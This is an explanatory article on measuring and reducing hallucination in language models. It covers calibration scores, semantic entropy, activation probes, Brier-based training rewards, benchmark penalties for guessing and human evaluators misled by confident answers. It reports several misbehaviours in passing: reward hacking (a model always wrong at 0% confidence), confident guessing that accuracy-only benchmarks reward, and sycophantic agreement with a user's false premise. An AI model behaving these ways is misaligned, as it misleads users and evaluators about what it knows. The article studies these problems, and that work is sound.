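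Accuracy is the same in all four rows. A model that is right 10% of the time and states 10% confidence in every answer also has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.

The Brier score is suitable for training because a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, stating 90% gives 0.33 and stating 100% gives 0.40, where lower is better. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule. ECE lacks the property, because a model can get a perfect ECE by stating its overall accuracy every time.

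### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy became widely known through a 2024 study in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong claims that are also arbitrary, meaning that the model's answer varies when only the random choices change. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered KRAS G12D.

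Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A second model compares the answers. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups, which is −Σ P ln P, where P is the probability of a group.

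A simpler version replaces the probabilities in step 3 with counts, and it performed about as well. If six of the ten answers said G12C and four said G12D, the entropy would be −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. These values rank answers by consistency, but they are not probabilities of being right, so an ECE computed directly from them would be meaningless. Farquhar and colleagues report AUROC instead.

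Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across five collections of questions and six open models, which were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Entropy computed on the exact wording reached 0.691, and P(True) reached 0.698 even though its prompt included up to twenty questions with known answers. A classifier that used the model's final activations as input and was trained on labelled answers scored 0.687, and it did worse when the training and test questions came from different collections.

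The grouping step also makes mistakes. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1 October 1998" in some attempts and "1998" in others. The program put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little coverage elsewhere. A program broke the biographies into 150 claims and wrote questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the program measured how much those answers and the original claim varied. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Another method, P(True), did slightly better only when the researchers discarded more than the most doubtful 20% of answers.

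### Reading the activations

A probe needs only one answer, so it takes less computing than generating ten answers to every question. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. They concentrated on names, dates, citations and similar details because a program can mark exactly where a detail like "1879" begins and ends, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

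Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labeled the training data. It picked out the details in long answers that Meta's Llama models had written to thousands of questions, and marked each detail as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The probe used activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Often only one token in a detail is wrong, as when a model writes "born in 2002" and only the last digits are false. Training therefore gave increasing weight to the highest score within each detail, so that the probe didn't have to give "born" a high score.

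On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. When the researchers also trained small additions to the model's layers, the AUROC rose to 0.90, but this changes the model, and they had to add a penalty to keep the change small. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a small neural network instead of a linear probe and reports better detection.

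These scores measure agreement with the labels, and the labels contain errors. When Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 labels, the person agreed with 84% of them. They also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling program caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. It also counted "not enough information" as a hallucination. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict what a web search would confirm. A fact-checking pipeline uses the same substitute for truth but needs much more computation.

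Probes trained on one model could also detect hallucinations in text that other models had written, so they can't be relying only on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. This is evidence against describing a probe as showing what the model "really" knows. The probe may have learned which sorts of detail tend to be invented, which is still useful for catching ordinary errors. It may be less useful for errors that training has made convincing, and a probe in Wen and colleagues' study failed to detect those.

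### Training a model to state its confidence

Reinforcement learning often makes stated confidence worse. Many developers train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to state anything below 100%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

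reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, a wrong one at full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one at zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely that is.

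Without the first c, the reward would be the Brier term alone, and a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. This would be an odd kind of reward hacking, since the model would be perfectly calibrated but always wrong. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that trained only for calibration allow this. Even with the first c, the problem returns if the Brier term is replaced with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated at 50% confidence, then has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at 0%, earns 0.

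To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table shows results on HotpotQA. Its last column shows the average ECE on six other sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions.

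| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
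| Reward with Brier term, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The figures in the second row are what the model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. It is wrong 37% of the time, so its ECE and Brier score would both be 0.37, and its stated confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The same model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than anything else in the table, but they were far too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it is nearly certain of the answer's tokens when it writes them.

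The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty before stating a percentage, its ECE fell only to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term reached 0.09 even without that step.

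The method requires knowing which answers are right, and HotpotQA comes with an answer key. For a biography or a medical explanation, the developer would have to use a fact-checking pipeline instead, and the model would become calibrated to the pipeline's scores. If the pipeline scored answers at 84% when their true precision was 75%, as in the earlier example, the model would learn to state 84% confidence.

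### When the same error keeps coming back

Agreement and semantic entropy both assume that a model without a good answer will give varying ones. This assumption fails when the model has learned something false. If it learned about bixonimania from the fake studies, it may well describe the disease the same way ten times out of ten, and the semantic entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover errors learned from training data or systematic failures of reasoning.

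The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes a study in which ChatGPT's answers could be consistent without being accurate. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether the research had supported each one. Average consistency rose from 80.2% in the 2024 test, which used ChatGPT-3.5, to 86.8% in the 2025 test, which used GPT-5 mini, and accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%. But the newer model recognised only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported.

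Those last two figures can both be true only if the research had supported at least 76% of the hypotheses. A program that always said "yes" would therefore have been right at least 76% of the time, with perfect consistency. When ChatGPT's ten answers agreed on an unsupported hypothesis, they were usually wrong.

Developers can also check confidence without an answer key by adding up the percentages a model gives to conflicting answers. If a model gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace with 80% confidence in one attempt and Munich with 70% in the next, the total is 150%, although at most one answer can be true. Damani and colleagues did this for the model they had trained. The sums clustered around 100% on HotpotQA and often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions. The check exposes overconfidence when a model's answers vary, but a model that wrongly answers "Munich" with 90% confidence every time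 would pass.

### Easy questions and hard ones

A model's calibration depends on the questions it is asked. Suppose the 200 answers in the earlier example were 100 easy ones about capital cities, with 95 right, and 100 hard ones about obscure birthdays, with 35 right. A model that states 65% confidence in every answer still has an overall ECE of 0, but it is underconfident by 30 points on the capitals and overconfident by 30 points on the birthdays. A developer who publishes only the overall figure hides both errors, and users who ask mostly about birthdays get a much less reliable model than they would expect from the overall ECE.

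A model's calibration can be much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on that dataset and an average of 0.21 on others, where its stated confidence and accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points. Every alternative they tried had a higher average error on those other datasets. Separate classifiers generalized even less well. One trained on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics and 0.55 on other subjects, which is close to guessing.

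Probes have a similar weakness. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on long answers also worked on short trivia answers, while one trained only on short answers did much worse on long ones. Short trivia questions are the easiest to label, so a developer in a hurry is likely to train on them, even though the resulting probe transfers less well.

A developer can reduce the problem by measuring calibration separately for each subject and level of difficulty, using questions like the ones users ask. But the hardest questions have the fewest trustworthy answers to measure against.

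### Humble wording

Most chatbot users never see a percentage, only phrases such as "it is likely that" or "I may be wrong". These phrases can carry the same information if they match how likely each answer is to be correct. Like the 65% in the earlier example, a warning at the end of every answer that the chatbot can make mistakes is true on average but doesn't help users judge any particular answer.

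To see whether hedges are informative, a developer can count them separately in right and wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 of them right. If it hedges 63 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, it hedges 90% of each, so hedged answers are no more likely to be wrong than the others. If it instead hedges 14 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, it hedges less than half as often, but its hedges are far more informative, because 63% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 10% of the rest.

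An evaluator who reads one answer at a time can't make this comparison. Both chatbots might write "I believe, though I'm not certain, that Einstein was born in Ulm", and a rater who likes modesty would approve of both answers. A reward model trained on those ratings would encourage hedging everywhere. Readers may also miss a useful hedge. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes a finding that people follow bad advice from automated systems partly "because they overlook cues signalling errors".

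### Answers that change from day to day

In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing chatbots repeatedly over time. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked the chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, starting in mid-July. The questions ranged from simple facts to the rules on voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and when the question was reworded.

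Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive questions. But several answers gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented old figures as current.

*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and describes some of their errors. Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in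 June 2025.

Gemini made one of its errors when asked how many people had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from 14,526, the total up to and including 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result, 12,210, still included the arrivals on 1 August.

A change in a model's answer from one day to the next is harder to interpret than a change between ten attempts made in the same minute. The model may have made different random choices, but its search may also have returned different pages, or the developer may have updated it overnight. Sometimes the correct answer has changed too, and the model's answer should change with it. A chatbot that named Starmer every day from June to September would have been wrong from July onwards.

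The test had only 22 questions, all about one country, so it can't give an error rate for chatbots in general. It also doesn't measure calibration in the strict sense, which would require a confidence value for every answer. But it bears on whether users can judge an answer's accuracy by its tone. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the answers came in the same confident tone whether they were correct, out of date or about something that had not yet happened. He called on AI companies to make their models name their sources and check facts that change against live, authoritative ones.

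## Scoring rules that reward guessing or admitting ignorance

A model's token probabilities can help to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, yet chatbots tend to give both in the same confident tone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of this on the way developers score answers. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, was at Georgia Tech. The *Nature* paper with the invented meanings of PGGB is a revised version of the same work, with an added experiment. The argument runs as follows:

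1. Pretraining makes a model imitate its training text, including how often the text makes a specific claim rather than admitting ignorance.
2. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has never read.
3. A model that imitates the text well will therefore make up some facts, even if the text contains no errors.
4. Post-training could remove these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know".
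5. Most evaluations give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher if it guesses.
6. Developers choose data, methods and models by these scores, so the guessing survives.

A mathematical proof supports the claims about pretraining, while the claims about post-training are based on simple arithmetic, a survey of benchmarks and a judgement about how developers behave.

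### Why a model invents facts even from clean text

The proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them drawn from error-free training text and half drawn at random from all the plausible false statements. The task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E possible false statements, the rule is to label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues show that

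error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. To find δ, add up the probabilities the model gives to everything it labels valid, and compare the total with the share of the training text that those statements make up. The difference is δ.

If a model is asked for the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data, one date is valid and 364 are false, so V is 1 and E is 364. The model has no information about the birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. It is right on the false half of the examples and wrong on the valid half, for a labeling error rate of 50%. Because it labels nothing valid, δ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate for generated answers of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when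 generating answers is 364/365, also 99.7%.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two tasks. A false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the pile, but if the model labels it valid, the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, at least twice as much. True statements that the model labels invalid lead to errors less directly. A model that matches its training text must assign about as much total probability to statements below the cutoff as those statements have in the text. True statements below the cutoff can account for at most V/E of that probability, and the rest goes to false statements.

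A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the lower bound on the error rate allows for this by subtracting δ. If the training text names a date 90% of the time, this model says "I don't know" far more often than the text does, so its δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining that keeps reducing the training penalty tends to shrink δ, because when a model gives too much total probability to the statements above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the penalty. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, measured at a single cutoff.

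### Facts that appear once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The share of observations that have turned up exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person, then about one in five further mentions would concern somebody new. Kalai and colleagues call this 20% the singleton rate. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

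error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of false answers that any question has. With a billion examples about birthdays, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0, the model gets at least 19% wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9 and the bound is useless.

The errors don't have to fall on facts the model has read only once. In a proof given in a supplement, Kalai and colleagues describe a model that remembers every birthday it has read and, when it does answer about anyone else, picks a date at random. Its error rate is close to the lower bound. The unread birthdays didn't influence training, so the proof can treat them as if they were chosen at random afterwards, and no training method can beat chance on those.

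The bound depends on strong assumptions. Each question must have a single right answer that can be written in only one way, and that answer must be drawn at random with equal chances and independently of all other answers. The training text must be free of errors and consist of the same kinds of questions and answers that the model will later face. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the text contains falsehoods or a fact has several wordings. Patterns in the text can reduce errors. For example, a first name such as Mildred narrows down a year of birth, so a model can guess the year better than chance without having read it.

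Facts that appear only once in the training data also don't explain every hallucination. Models often invent academic references, yet few real ones should appear only once, because CVs, personal web pages and other papers mention the same work. Kalai and colleagues attribute some of the remaining errors to a poor match between the model and the task. For example, in ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process a word like that as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

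An earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, did not include questions or the answer "I don't know". As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it also did not define truth separately from the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a model that repeated Philip Roth's account of his own novel would have been hallucinating until Wikipedia changed its entry. The newer proof works with any division of statements into valid ones and errors.

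Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished chatbot. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would imitate its training text poorly, but only pretraining optimizes for that imitation. Declining appropriately doesn't require a large model either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a small model with no Māori, which can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

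### Why guessing wins

An evaluation that reports accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. On 3,650 questions about birthdays the model doesn't know, guessing would gain about ten points and produce about 3,640 false birthdays. Web search reduces the number of such questions, but when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

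Kalai and colleagues showed the effect in two OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, using SimpleQA. Its 4,326 questions ask for facts such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president, and a grading program marks each reply as right, wrong or no answer. The researchers ran each model once with the questions alone and once with an instruction to always make a best guess.

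| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini had the higher accuracy but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its earlier accuracy was lower because it had declined to answer, not because it knew less. It had also been right to decline, since fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were correct. The instruction to guess made it answer about another 62% of the questions but raised its accuracy by only 6 points.

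The same pair of models is also evidence that developers don't go by accuracy alone, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower score. Still, in Damani and colleagues' study, rewarding a model only for whether its answers were right pushed its stated confidence close to 100%, as predicted.

### Putting a price on errors

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

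p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above 0 when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The preprint lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula, t/(1 − t) for a threshold t, gives 3. The *Nature* version also lists 3.

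Exams have long used such penalties. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question, which put the threshold for answering at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. A developer can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

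Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. One guesses when it is unsure and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The other is cautious, declining 40 questions and getting 54 right and 6 wrong.

| Score | Guesser | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (L = 0) | 60 | 54 |
| L = 1 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 54 − 6 = 48 |
| L = 3 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 54 − 18 = 36 |
| L = 9 | 60 − 360 = −300 | 54 − 54 = 0 |

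Even a small penalty, anything above about 0.18, moves the cautious model ahead. At L = 9, the cautious model scores no better than one that declines every question, because 90% of the answers it gave were right, which is exactly the break-even accuracy at that penalty.

### Telling the model how errors count

Evaluators have usually applied penalties without telling the model the rule. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question, and call the result an open rubric. A model can then adjust how freely it guesses, as students guess more in an exam without negative marking.

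In February 2026 they tried this on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using all the SimpleQA questions. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. They wanted to know whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If the answers agree, the model gives the first one. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

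Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without the check, followed by the score with it.

| Model | Hidden rule, L = 0 | Hidden rule, L = 1 | Stated rule, L = 0 | Stated rule, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
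| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under a hidden rule, the difference between the scores at L = 0 and L = 1 is the share of wrong answers. The check cut that share from 28% to 9% for Gemini, and removed about two thirds of GPT-5's and Grok's wrong answers and a third of Claude's. It also discarded some right answers, which lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy would reject it.

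A penalty of 1 was enough on its own to reward the check, which helped every model whether or not the question included the rule. Including the rule also lets a model guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when they do. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess, because it had been declining questions it could sometimes answer.

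The small gains in the column for a stated rule with no penalty come from a different procedure. The instructions there ruled out abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The check also takes three model calls per question, and the scores don't account for the extra calls.

The researchers also stated penalties of 3 and 9 in the questions. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but still too few. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, which is below the break-even point set by the question.

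### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, to see how common accuracy-only scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, and the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro. On SWE-bench, a programming test, a patch that doesn't work scores the same as an admission that no working patch was found.

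Of the benchmarks reviewed, only WildBench, in which a model grades replies to real users out of ten, gave partial credit for admitting ignorance. But its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so a model may still score higher by making something up than by saying it doesn't know.

The sample is small, and a different choice of tests would show more credit for admitting ignorance. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, also includes a test of social bias that its main leaderboard leaves out. "I don't know" is the right answer to many of that test's questions. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

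Some scoreboards have since changed. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, among the nine tests in its main Intelligence Index. In another index, the company uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of change to existing scoreboards because they doubted that separate hallucination tests could outweigh hundreds of accuracy scores.

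### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Its main figure, the net score, is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and ranges from −100 to 100. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore L = 1, so answering raises a model's expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

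When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from the two versions are not comparable. The table lists the leaders on the new version as of 1 November 2026, using data from the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "High", "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much reasoning a model does.

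| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Accuracy is a share of all questions. The hallucination rate is a share of only the questions that a model did not get right:

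hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The two figures have different denominators, so adding them or dividing one by the other gives a meaningless number. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 at its max setting got 68% of the questions right, and its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it did not get right, which is about 22/32, or 69%. So when it lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, but wrong answers made up about a quarter of its right and wrong answers combined (22 out of 90).

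Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. If neither model changed its answers, Fable would lead by 9 points with no penalty, while Carbon would lead by 8 points with a penalty of L = 1 and by about 43 with L = 3.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declines every question scores 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score ranked third at best, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Hallucination rate and net score are easy to mix up. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon ranks first for net score, and Argon has the lower hallucination rate.

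Developers could train on the questions that Artificial Analysis has made public, but there is no sign that this has raised scores. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

### Objections to penalties

The choice of penalty can seem arbitrary, because no single L suits both a made-up acronym, which does little harm, and a made-up weight limit for a lift, which could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues agree, but argue that the rule only has to be clear, not ideal, because a good model can adapt to whichever threshold it is given, and an evaluator can test several. This works as long as the evaluator reports the scores separately. Anyone who wants a single ranking still has to choose or combine penalties, and that choice can determine which model ranks first, as it does between Carbon and Fable. Ranking by accuracy also involves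 a choice of penalty, because it sets L at 0 and so scores a false weight limit the same as "I don't know".

A model may also learn to follow a scoring rule only when the prompt states one. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine rarely specify a penalty for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with hidden rules are closer to ordinary use. The wording of a prompt can matter a lot, since an instruction to guess cut GPT-5-mini's non-answers from 63% to under 2%. A developer could put a threshold in the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, and could run tests both with and without a stated rule. The experiment used only models that were already trained, so it can't show whether a model trained with stated penalties would be equally careful without them.

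Abstention can also withhold knowledge that someone could use. A programmer who can test a suggestion in ten seconds may well want one that has a 30% chance of working. If a model is sure only that a birthday falls in autumn, making it choose between naming a date and saying nothing also loses that partial knowledge. The preprint recommends that a model give the most useful reply that clears the threshold, which here would be "sometime in autumn". Graders would then have to give credit for vaguer answers, which have no obvious place in SimpleQA's three categories. Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, but argue that three are better than two.

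Finally, these scoring rules require knowing which answers are wrong. SimpleQA has an answer key, and each question has one short answer. For long answers, Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they note that degrees of error would be more natural. Under the strict rule, a biography with twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has a 36% chance of being entirely right. At L = 1 the model should refuse to write it, although on average 19 of the 20 claims would be true. Scoring each claim separately avoids this problem, but few biographies come with an answer key, so the score depends on an evaluator.

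A penalty deters guessing only if the evaluator catches the wrong answers. Suppose the penalty L is 3 and an evaluator accepts every right answer but also 40% of the wrong ones. A wrong answer then loses 1.4 points on average instead of 3, and the confidence threshold for answering falls from 75% to 58%. If the evaluator accepts 80% of the wrong answers, a wrong answer earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance however little the model knows.

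## When human evaluators take persuasive answers for correct ones

When there is no answer key, wrong answers often have to be caught by a person who has only a few minutes and doesn't know the subject well. In a reading test, Wen and colleagues gave such evaluators three minutes to read a passage, a question and the model's argument, although the average passage alone takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

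Evaluators who can't check most of what an argument rests on judge it by whether it sounds sure, looks thorough, fits what they already believe and cites evidence. These cues have some value, because a person who knows a subject usually sounds surer than one who is guessing. But a language model can easily write in a confident tone or add a reference, whether or not its answer is right.

### Tone, length and agreement

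In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and had people mark the errors in them. Assertiveness distorted the marking, and people also preferred the assertive outputs. So asking evaluators to look for errors instead of asking which answer they like isn't enough. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistencies. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes a model's outputs more assertive.

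Some figures on length come from a website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes there in seven weeks. They fitted a formula in which the chance that answer A beats answer B is

σ(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × d)

where σ is the logistic function, d is the difference between the answers in some feature, on a normalized scale, and β shows how strongly that feature goes with winning votes. For length, β was 0.334. If two models are equally strong and d is 1, the longer answer wins 58% of the time. On requests to look up a fact, β was 0.156, which brings the figure down to 54%.

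A preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake. Only 19% of the questions were factual lookups, and someone who asks for an analysis may want a long one. The figures are also correlations, so some of the effect may come from longer answers being better. Wen and colleagues cite a clearer case of harm, in which a model trained on a reward model built from StackExchange upvotes wrote long answers of lower quality.

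Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, through flattery or agreement, at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school. He didn't, but a sycophantic answer would supply reasons anyway, and a user who believes the story may well find that more helpful than a correction. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers of this kind, but note that its human experiments used a model instructed to deceive. The experiments show that people can fall for such answers, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

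### Links that nobody opens

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that reference links, which should help readers check an answer, raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. In their preregistered experiment, a representative sample of 4,927 American adults read Google's AI-written answers to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines, and rated on a seven-point scale how accurate, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed.

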